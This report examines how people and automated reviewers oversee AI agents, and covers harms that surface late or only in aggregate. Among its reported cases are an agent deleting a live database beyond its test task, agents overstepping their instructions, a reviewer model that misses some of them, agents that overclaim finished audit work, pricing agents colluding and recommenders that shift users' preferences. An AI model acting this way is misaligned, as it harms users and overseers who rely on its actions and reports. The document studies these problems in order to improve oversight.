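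Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a key, while Abdelwahab says keys with narrower access existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Each had a business to protect. On either account, nobody had decided that an agent doing test work should be able to delete live data.

### Asking less often

People reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual requests, so one remedy is to save their attention for actions that are consequential or hard to undo. In the system that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, the agent may read and search files freely, and may edit files inside the project because the user can review those changes afterwards. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, need a check.

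Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions could do lasting damage. A reviewer who spends a careful minute on each of those 20 needs 20 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours to check all 1,000. Mistakes among the 20 also do more damage on average, so each minute of review is more likely to be worthwhile.

But someone has to sort the actions beforehand, and they can misjudge them. For example, a key for managing web addresses looked harmless to PocketOS. Individually harmless steps can also cause damage together, and a reviewer who sees only the last step may not realise it.

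There is also little direct evidence that people examine rare requests carefully. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Asking less often removes one cause of inattention, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the remaining requests.

### Testing the reviewers

Green reports that British and European data-protection guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor measure for agents, because a reviewer of a very reliable agent should almost always agree with it, and pressure to disagree more would lead reviewers to block good actions.

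An employer can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. The planted errors change only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous can run. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%.

Planted errors can also make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The employee in the earlier example bore a tenth of the loss from a mistake, so a one-minute check saved him only about three seconds on average. If one request in 100 is planted, and missing it means three hours of retraining, the same check saves him another 86 seconds on average, which is more than the minute it takes.

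Anthropic's experiment measured attention but didn't test whether regularly planting mistakes improves it. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted mistakes, and these only cover the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. Random audits, in which a skilled person thoroughly examines a sample of finished work, can find mistakes that nobody expected.

Audits need large samples, though. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and an auditor never misses an error, she must examine about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours. For the same chance of finding a disaster that happens once in 100,000 actions, she would need 5,000 hours, and the damage would already be done. Audits are good for estimating how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but not for catching rare disasters like the one at PocketOS.

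### Automated reviewers

A second AI model can check every action without fatigue. The reviewer in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the reviewer directly. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

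The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, while people had caught 13.6%. There were only six cases in which a tester caught a command that the reviewer allowed. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

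These mistakes expose a weakness in passing hard cases to people, who hear about actions the machine has blocked repeatedly but not about those it wrongly allowed. Anthropic could instead send a person everything the first pass flags. That pass misses only 6.6% of overstepping actions, but it also flags 85 of every 1,000 harmless ones, compared with four after the second pass. To do as well as the second pass, the person would have to catch about 89% of the flagged overstepping actions. Given how the testers performed, involving people more often would probably make the result worse.

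Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Anthropic didn't assign people to one method or the other and a model graded the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Despite these results, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

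### Facts a person can check

A person who reviews a high-stakes change needs to know what it will do, and the agent's own description may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident. If the PocketOS agent's later statement was accurate, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system. A summary by the agent would have repeated that assumption, and a careful reviewer might well have approved the deletion.

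A useful summary takes its facts from a source other than the agent. Railway was better placed than the agent to identify what was on the volume. If Railway had warned that the request would remove a live database and its backups, a reviewer would have had information to act on. Similarly, a payment request can show the payee and amount from the bank's records, and a code change can come with a list of the files it alters.

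The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. Green points to studies in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its answer. A person reviewing an agent could first write down which systems she expects a task to change, then compare her list with the actual one. If she had written "test system only", she would be more likely to notice a live database on the actual list.

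This works less well when the consequences don't fit into a short list, as with thousands of lines of new code. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues split the work into small pieces, which makes each piece easier to review. But planning the pieces takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, and the regular practice that maintains this skill can also serve as an audit. At the insurer whose agent settles 400 claims a day, each of the four remaining clerks could settle five randomly chosen claims a day before seeing the agent's decision. Together they would cover 5% of the claims. In 20 working days they would compare 400 of the agent's decisions with their own, and if the agent wrongly refused 2% of claims, the sample would include about eight wrongful refusals.

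At 15 claims a day per clerk, this takes a third of each clerk's time. It would cost about $67,000 a year at the salaries assumed earlier, far less than the $800,000 for keeping 16 clerks in reserve. But four clerks with recent practice still couldn't replace the agent during an outage. The clerks may also be wrong when they disagree with the agent, so someone has to investigate each disagreement.

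### A ceiling on autonomy

Some researchers would rather restrict what kinds of agent people build than rely on reviewers. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code, and people control no part of the process.

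Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control to AI agents. Developers can block only the dangerous functions they know about, and an agent that writes its own code can create others. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and they favor limiting agents to levels of autonomy where people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

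An obvious objection to limiting agents' autonomy is that autonomy makes them useful. Even Mitchell and colleagues say that assistance and efficiency can increase with it. Anthropic reports that organisations using its automated reviewer produce about 25% more code changes, although those that adopted it may already have been more productive. On this view, limits should depend on the stakes, so an agent could work freely on a prototype but would need close supervision around a payroll system.

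The PocketOS incident is evidence against using the level of autonomy as the test. A fourth-level system could also have made the single call to an existing function that caused the damage. A fifth-level agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer may have nothing valuable to destroy. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by defining full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", but then the constraints provide the protection, whatever the agent's level.

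The same case shows how easily people can misjudge the stakes. The task was routine work on a test system, so a rule based on the task would have allowed almost anything, but the stakes depended on what the agent could reach. A company also benefits from rating its own stakes as low, and a fixed ceiling gives it less room to do so. That makes a ceiling attractive where one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, as with missile launches. Even there, human control helped in 1980 because people had separate sources of evidence and time to compare them.

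### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mostly bases its oversight requirements on risk. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

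These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under the 2027 date, but a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

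Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. It requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. But even training doesn't reliably prevent the bias, so awareness alone may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses how hard it will be to enforce the awareness requirement.

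The article calls for effective oversight but doesn't specify how to prove it, so it only partly answers Green's criticism. A developer could show that overseers have a stop button and a warning about automation bias, even if the overseers miss most errors. Tests of how many deliberately planted errors they catch would be more convincing evidence.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if they worked independently.

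## Harms that appear late

A reviewer, whether a person or another model, can catch only what is visible during the review. Some of an agent's mistakes look harmless at that point but cause damage months or years later. Losses can build up over a long task, a flaw can have no effect until circumstances change, and an agent with a long-term goal can slowly change things nobody asked it to change.

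### A document after a hundred edits

If an agent edits a document repeatedly and each edit leaves 99.5% of the content intact, the intact share after *n* edits is 0.995^*n*, which is 90% after 20 edits and about 61% after 100. A single edit damages two lines in 400, which is easy to miss. To keep 95% of the document after 100 edits, each edit would have to preserve about 99.95%.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban et al., 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, such as splitting a file into parts and merging them again. A perfect round trip would restore the original, so the researchers could measure damage without expert-written answers. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4)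 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

The researchers took a few models to 100 edits by cycling through the same tasks. The table sets two of them beside the arithmetic.

| Edits | Intact if each edit preserves 99.5% | GPT 5.4 | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 20 | 90% | 73% | 49% |
| 50 | 78% | 66% | 39% |
| 100 | 61% | 59% | 33% |

GPT 5.4 ends up close to the calculated result but does most of its damage early. If it had kept losing content at the rate of the first 20 edits, only about 21% would have been left at the end. Perhaps a model soon damages the parts it handles badly, which leaves less for it to damage later.

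The averages also don't show sudden drops. About 80% of the damage came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while other round trips were nearly perfect. With GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure within two edits and 55% within 20. Nearly half of the runs without a failure in the first two edits therefore had one by the 20th. A user who checks only the first few edits carefully would miss most of these failures.

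Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the leading ones did it mostly by introducing errors into content they kept. A reader may notice a missing table, but a wrong figure in a table can go unnoticed until someone relies on it.

Newer models do much better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content over 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%. The study predates Astra and Fable, which may do better still. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, preserving 91% of the content in those of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% in those ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from its workspace raised its overall score to 77.8%, while giving it tools to run code and handle files lowered the score to 68.3%.

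Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test, with little human checking between steps and simpler software than commercial products use. Microsoft has an interest in making this point because it sells such products. But Microsoft's figures also show that Python code lost less than 1% on average, which supports the point because it shows that long delegated tasks don't have to damage documents badly.

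Spreadsheets seem to be harder. *DocOps* (2026), a test that inspects the files agents produce, found success rates near zero on long, complex Excel tasks. Agents sometimes broke formulas beyond repair or turned structured content into plain text.

### When checking each step helps

An obvious remedy is to check the work after every step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a task that succeeds only if all *n* steps are right. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

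Now add a checker. It flags a wrong step with probability *c*, and the agent then repairs that step with probability *r*. The checker also flags a correct step with probability *f*, and the needless correction breaks it with probability *b*. The chance that a step ends up right becomes

*p*′ = *p* × (1 − *f* × *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

Suppose the checker catches 80% of errors, the agent repairs 80% of those, the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and the agent breaks 20% of those. Each step is then right about 97% of the time, and the ten-step task succeeds 76% of the time instead of 60%. But if the same checker works with an agent that gets 99% of steps right, success falls from 90% to 87%, because there are so few errors to repair that the agent breaks more steps than it fixes. A company that upgrades its agent may need to upgrade the checker as well.

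Adding more agents doesn't necessarily correct an error. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers put a wrong name into a message that agents were passing along a chain. The name survived three more handovers in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. The error was hard to correct because nothing else in the message revealed the right name, but many account numbers and dates can't be worked out from the rest of a message either.

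### Flaws that wait

Finished work can contain a flaw that causes no problems for a long time. An agent might write booking software that assumes every customer is in one time zone. The software works until the company opens an office abroad, perhaps two years later. Testing may not reveal the flaw, because testers usually check software against the company's current offices.

Researchers look for warning signs because they can't wait for every such flaw to surface. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) followed open-source projects month by month and compared those that had adopted coding agents with similar projects. After adoption, warnings from automated code checkers rose by roughly 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by roughly 39%. Both increases persisted even where gains in speed faded. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes an earlier study of projects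 that adopted the coding tool Cursor, which found increases of 30% and 41%. In that study, the decline in quality slowed later work.

Studies that follow individual pieces of code are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 26,283 merged changes for 90 days, some made by people and the rest by five commercial agents. An automated search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the people's. Developers later reverted 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate.

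Kraishan also concludes that no agent's code needed more upkeep per line than human code. This measure favors agents that make large changes, because it divides the number of later edits to one file by the size of the original change. The typical change was 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans. Two later edits to each would give Claude Code a score of 0.4 per 100 lines and the human 3.8.

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by counting edits per file. They followed 508 agent-written files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the agent-written files received about half as many edits as the human-written ones, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Agent-written files averaged about 0.36 bug fixes, compared with about 0.56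 for human-written files.

Code may get few edits because it is good, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also be avoiding code they find hard to understand, or that nobody may be using it. People may also give agents the simpler and better-specified tasks.

Both sets of findings can be correct. A project may become harder to understand because agents add so much to it, even if each file is as good as a person would have written. The case for a decline in security is weaker. *A Few Pages of Markdown* notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase in vulnerabilities from AI help, and Kraishan's comparison favours the agents.

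Neither Kraishan nor Sawada and colleagues followed the code long enough to learn much about flaws that surface late. If a dormant flaw has the same chance of surfacing each day, and half of such flaws surface within a year, only about 16% would surface within 90 days and 29% within six months. The code in both studies also came from agents in use between December 2024 and July 2025. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (September 2026), a published plan for a larger study, still described the long-term effect on software quality as "largely unexplored".

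### When success is the problem

The time-zone flaw is a mistake, but a system can also cause delayed harm by achieving a long-term goal. In 2023 Chan and colleagues used the example of recommendation systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next. Some companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that raise a numerical score. If the score measures engagement over months, anything that makes the user more engaged later raises it, including a change in what the user likes.

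Suppose a user sees one item a day and clicks on 50% of local news stories and 30% of celebrity gossip. If she saw only gossip for ten days, she would develop a lasting taste for it and click on 70% of it from then on. Over 100 days, showing her only local news would get an average of 50 clicks. Showing her only gossip would get 66, with 3 in the first ten days and 63 in the other 90. A system trained to maximise the next click would show her local news, but one trained to maximise clicks over any period longer than 20 days would score higher by changing her taste. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or mentioning her preferences in the system's goal.

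The theoretical papers that Chan and colleagues cite establish that such an incentive exists, meaning only that a system would score higher if it changed the user's preferences. A system may never learn to do this in training, for instance because the data are too noisy to connect today's recommendation with next month's clicks. A short horizon doesn't fully protect users. Chan and colleagues note that even simple predictive systems can, depending on their training, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

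Real platforms provide much less evidence. By 2023, Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. But Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence for many of the harms attributed to social media, such as political polarisation and poor mental health, and many of these harms don't involve algorithms with long horizons. Measuring the manipulation of preferences on a real platform remained an open problem.

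A company could test for the effect by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained on the next click and others to one trained on long-run engagement, then asking both groups months later what they want to see. A difference between the groups would not by itself show harm, because a recommender that introduces someone to jazz also changes her preferences, and she may be glad of it.

In the 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues imagine a hiring agent whose goal is to continually recruit the people who will contribute most to a company in the long run. It screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the decisions and later analyses how well the recruits perform. The agent would never see how the people it rejected would have done. If it wrongly turned away good candidates from one group, its recruits might still perform well, and its record could look excellent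 for years.

### What a delay costs

For a fault that does steady damage, the total harm is roughly

*H* = *h* × (*D* + *R*)

where *h* is the harm per day, *D* is the number of days until someone notices the fault, and *R* is the number of days it takes to repair. Take the insurer whose agent wrongly refuses eight claims a day. If the insurer notices after 90 days and needs ten more to fix the agent, 800 customers lose out. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 400, and halving the detection time would reduce it to 440.

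Halving the error rate and halving the detection time prevent about the same number of wrongful refusals only if the repair is quick. If detection and repair each took 90 days, there would be 1,440 wrongful refusals in total. Halving the error rate would then prevent 720 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 360.

Faster detection may still be the easier improvement. The insurer can't retrain its supplier's model, but if its remaining clerks keep settling a random 5% of claims themselves, they could spot a pattern within weeks.

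Delay costs even more when other work builds on the fault. Suppose each day someone adds one more program that relies on a faulty calculation, and every such program then does the same daily harm. After *T* days the total is roughly

½ × *h* × *T*²

so halving *T* cuts the harm to a quarter, while halving *h* only halves it. Damage that happens all at once is the opposite case. When an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, noticing sooner helps with the recovery but can't prevent the loss.

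An agent's report can lengthen *D*, because a manager who believes that the agent has read every file in an audit has little reason to order another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents reviews to do, including a security audit of 100 files with planted flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of them (68%) the agent explicitly claimed to have done more than it had.

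### Is this any different from other technology?

Bridges corrode over time, and programmers left bugs for their successors long before agents existed, so a sceptic could say that agents create an ordinary maintenance problem that calls for ordinary inspections and repairs. The studies of individual changes give this view some support, since the agents' code was on the whole no worse than people's.

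But agents produce more changes, so flaws can build up faster even if each change is as safe as before. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. If one change in 100 contained a dormant flaw throughout that period, the firm was adding about three times as many flaws a month by the end, with about half as many reviewers per pull request.

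People may also know less about agent-written code when a flaw appears. A programmer can often ask a colleague why she wrote something a certain way, but the person who asked an agent for the code may never have understood it. People still do most of the later work on such code, and made 83% of the later edits to the agent-written files that Sawada and colleagues followed.

Long-term goals are the strongest reason to treat agents differently from ordinary technology. Training can reinforce a recommender's side effects if they raise its score, and a system that learns its own strategy may cause side effects that nobody thought to measure. Corrosion in a bridge isn't reinforced in this way, and inspectors know what to look for. However, this argument depends more on theory than on observations of real platforms.

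Agents can also shorten the delay. A company could have an agent reread all its code every night, which would be far too expensive with human reviewers. The agent might find old human mistakes as well as new ones. Claude has already found flaws in Firefox this way. But a company that adopts agents to save labour has to spend some of the savings on these searches and on people to fix the mistakes.

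## Harms that show only in aggregate

Some faults never become visible to any single employer, because the evidence is spread across many. If the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined were slightly biased, an employer using it could search its records every year without detecting the bias.

### A gap of one percentage point

Suppose the agent selects 10% of applicants from one group and 9% of equally qualified applicants from another. Out of every 1,000 people in the second group, it rejects 910 instead of 900. Ten of those people missed out on a place because of the bias, but nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 900. A manager who reviews one of these rejections has about a 1% chance of picking one of the ten, and even then the stated reason, such as too little experience, may look sound.

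The employer can compare the two groups instead. To detect a difference between selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it needs roughly this many applicants in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 9%, *n* is about 13,500.

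An employer with 500 applicants in each group would select about 50 (10%) from one and 45 (9%) from the other. A fair agent would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than half the time. If the employer used a test that raises a false alarm about a fair agent 5% of the time, it would detect the bias only about 8% of the time. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-treated group's as a warning sign, but this gap would not trigger it because 9% is nine-tenths of 10%.

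If 27 such employers pooled their records, they would have 13,500 applicants per group and an 80% chance of finding the bias. Among a million applicants from the second group, the same one-point fall means 10,000 fewer people get a place.

Pooling works only if the employers' agents are biased in the same direction, since opposite biases would cancel out. It can also mislead, because a group that applies more often for jobs that few people get will have a lower combined selection rate even if every employer is fair. Employers also need to know each applicant's group, which many applications don't state.

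### When employers share a model

Agents built on the same model are more likely to favor the same options and reject the same people. Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they all use an identical screen, the chance is 80%.

| How the ten employers screen | Applicants rejected everywhere | Total interviews | Interviews per person who gets any |
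|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 107 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Five share a screen, five are independent | 262 | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| All share a screen | 800 | 2,000 | 10 |

The total number of interviews stays the same, but fewer people get them when employers share a screening system. Each employer sees 200 interviews and 800 rejections either way, so it can't tell from its own records whether other employers use the same system.

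Employers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. If one employer overlooks a good candidate, a second employer may spot her, unless it uses the same algorithm. They stress that this doesn't always happen. A shared algorithm that is accurate enough may still be better for everyone.

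### How alike the models are

Different models make partly overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

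Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models from 2024 or earlier. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job.

In a second simulation, applicants could choose between offers. When firms shared a model, people who found a job got one they liked better, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The simulation covered only one round of hiring, and over a career the same people might lose in every round.

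*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether shared errors fall more heavily on some groups. Ten open-weight models from ten companies each chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age, and kept everything else the same. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If the models had made independent, evenly balanced choices, about 1% of applicants would have met that definition.

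The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

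These were fairly small models choosing between short, artificial profiles, so the percentages don't predict what happens to real applicants. The comparison with human employers is more informative. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which American employers discriminated against Black applicants, some much more than others. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced firm could therefore try a fairer one, which would be harder if most firms used models with the same bias.

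### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether applicants can prove a pattern like this. Workday's recruitment software handled almost one million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Many customers, however, don't use its AI tools. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023, says that companies using those tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports.

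The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of "disparate impact", in which a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants. They argued that separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

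Their experts report that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would predict, and for women more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. These figures measure how hard it is to explain a gap by chance, not how large the gap is. With about 557,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 10% and 9% would also be 18 standard deviations apart. Courts usually look for about two standard deviations. In a pay case against Bloomberg, women earned 3.1% less than comparable men, but that gap was only 1.64 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court Recommends Denial Of Class Certification*.

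The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends, which suggests that no person made those decisions. The timing is evidence of automation but not necessarily of AI, because a simple program that rejects applicants without a required licence could also send rejections at those hours.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the larger class and break up the age group. It denies that its tools discriminate, and argues that a single trial couldn't produce an answer that applies to everyone, because its customers configure the tools differently and make their own decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's filings also say that applicants described the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence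 by itself, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and a small bias would change only how often that happens. The filings, as summarised there, also say that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and couldn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

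Workday's main argument would make a diffuse harm harder to prove. Only pooled records can reveal a small bias, but they don't show a common cause if each employer used the software in its own way. Applicants would then have to sue employers one at a time, and many employers have too few applicants for the bias to show. Many people also don't know that an employer used AI, which may be why there have been few such cases, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

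The experiments on language models can't fill the gap in the evidence. The models that Bone and colleagues tested tended to favour Black and female applicants, the opposite of what the lawsuit alleges. The results match the allegations only on age.

### Rents and other prices

Harm from pricing can be similarly hard to see, because a tenant who is quoted a rent can't tell what the landlord would have charged otherwise. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents together.

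That December the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* that such software cost tenants whose landlords used it an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Any one tenant could easily mistake the extra $70 for an ordinary rent increase.

RealPage agreed to settle the federal case in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data used to train RealPage's models must be at least a year old. Because of the settlement, no trial tested how much the software had raised rents.

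Restricting shared data may not be enough if pricing agents can keep prices high without it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to one another, yet they soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

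The agents ran on a model that is now old, and the simulated market had very few sellers and no new competitors, whereas high prices in a real market attract rivals. German petrol stations provide some real-world evidence, though about simpler software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted pricing programs. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted one. An inspector who examined only one station's program might therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

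### A failure that everyone saw

Automated systems can also fail together in ways that are immediately visible. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales and American share prices plunged. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators published a detailed explanation less than five months later.

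The crash, like a biased hiring market, came from many systems acting together, and no single program had to be faulty. But investigators had exact records of every trade and could easily compare prices with those from a few minutes earlier. If the same fall had taken three years, they would have struggled to distinguish it from an ordinary decline. Rents and rejection rates usually change slowly and for many reasons, so there is no clear earlier level to compare them with.

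### Young workers and rival explanations

Employment is much better recorded than hiring decisions are, but the cause of a change can still be hard to establish. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap of that size can arise without anyone losing a job. If firms that used to hire five graduates now hire four, the fifth gets another rejection and can't tell whether AI played a part.

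AI may have had nothing to do with the fall in young workers in the jobs most exposed to it. These are mostly desk jobs, and many can be done from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms that moved to remote work may have found them harder to train and hired fewer. That would produce the same pattern, with little change among older workers. High interest rates or a correction after technology companies hired too many people might also have contributed.

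One way to separate these explanations is to compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. In the 2025 version of their study, the Stanford economists found that the gap persisted when they left out jobs suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but other differences between exposed jobs and the rest could still contribute to the gap.

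*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found that AI chatbots had no detectable effect on the workers' earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Danish and American results could both be right, because people who already have jobs may be unaffected while employers hire fewer newcomers, and the two countries' labour markets differ.

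None of this research isolates the effect of agents. Economists usually measure exposure by the tasks that AI could help with, so a programmer counts as exposed whether her employer uses an agent, a chatbot or neither. The Danish data also come from a period when few people used agents at work. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, these figures couldn't show how much of it came from agents.

### From older software to agents

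The evidence of aggregate harm from agents is mostly indirect. The strongest real-world evidence, on rents and petrol, concerns older pricing software. Language models have made correlated errors and set high prices in experiments, but nobody has documented agents causing either harm across an actual market. Workday's disputed tools search for, compare and score applicants, and the company says its customers decide whom to hire.

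Stein goes further in his study of agents' tools, writing that structural risks, which arise from wide use rather than one system's failure, "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". He offers this judgement as background, not as a finding, and his counts of tools and downloads couldn't reveal a pattern of biased hiring or a slow rise in prices.

A lack of complaints from employers wouldn't reveal much either. Suppose 100 employers, each with 500 applicants per group, tested their own hiring agents. About eight employers would get a warning if every agent had the one-point bias, and about five would if none did. That difference is too small to show whether the agents are biased.

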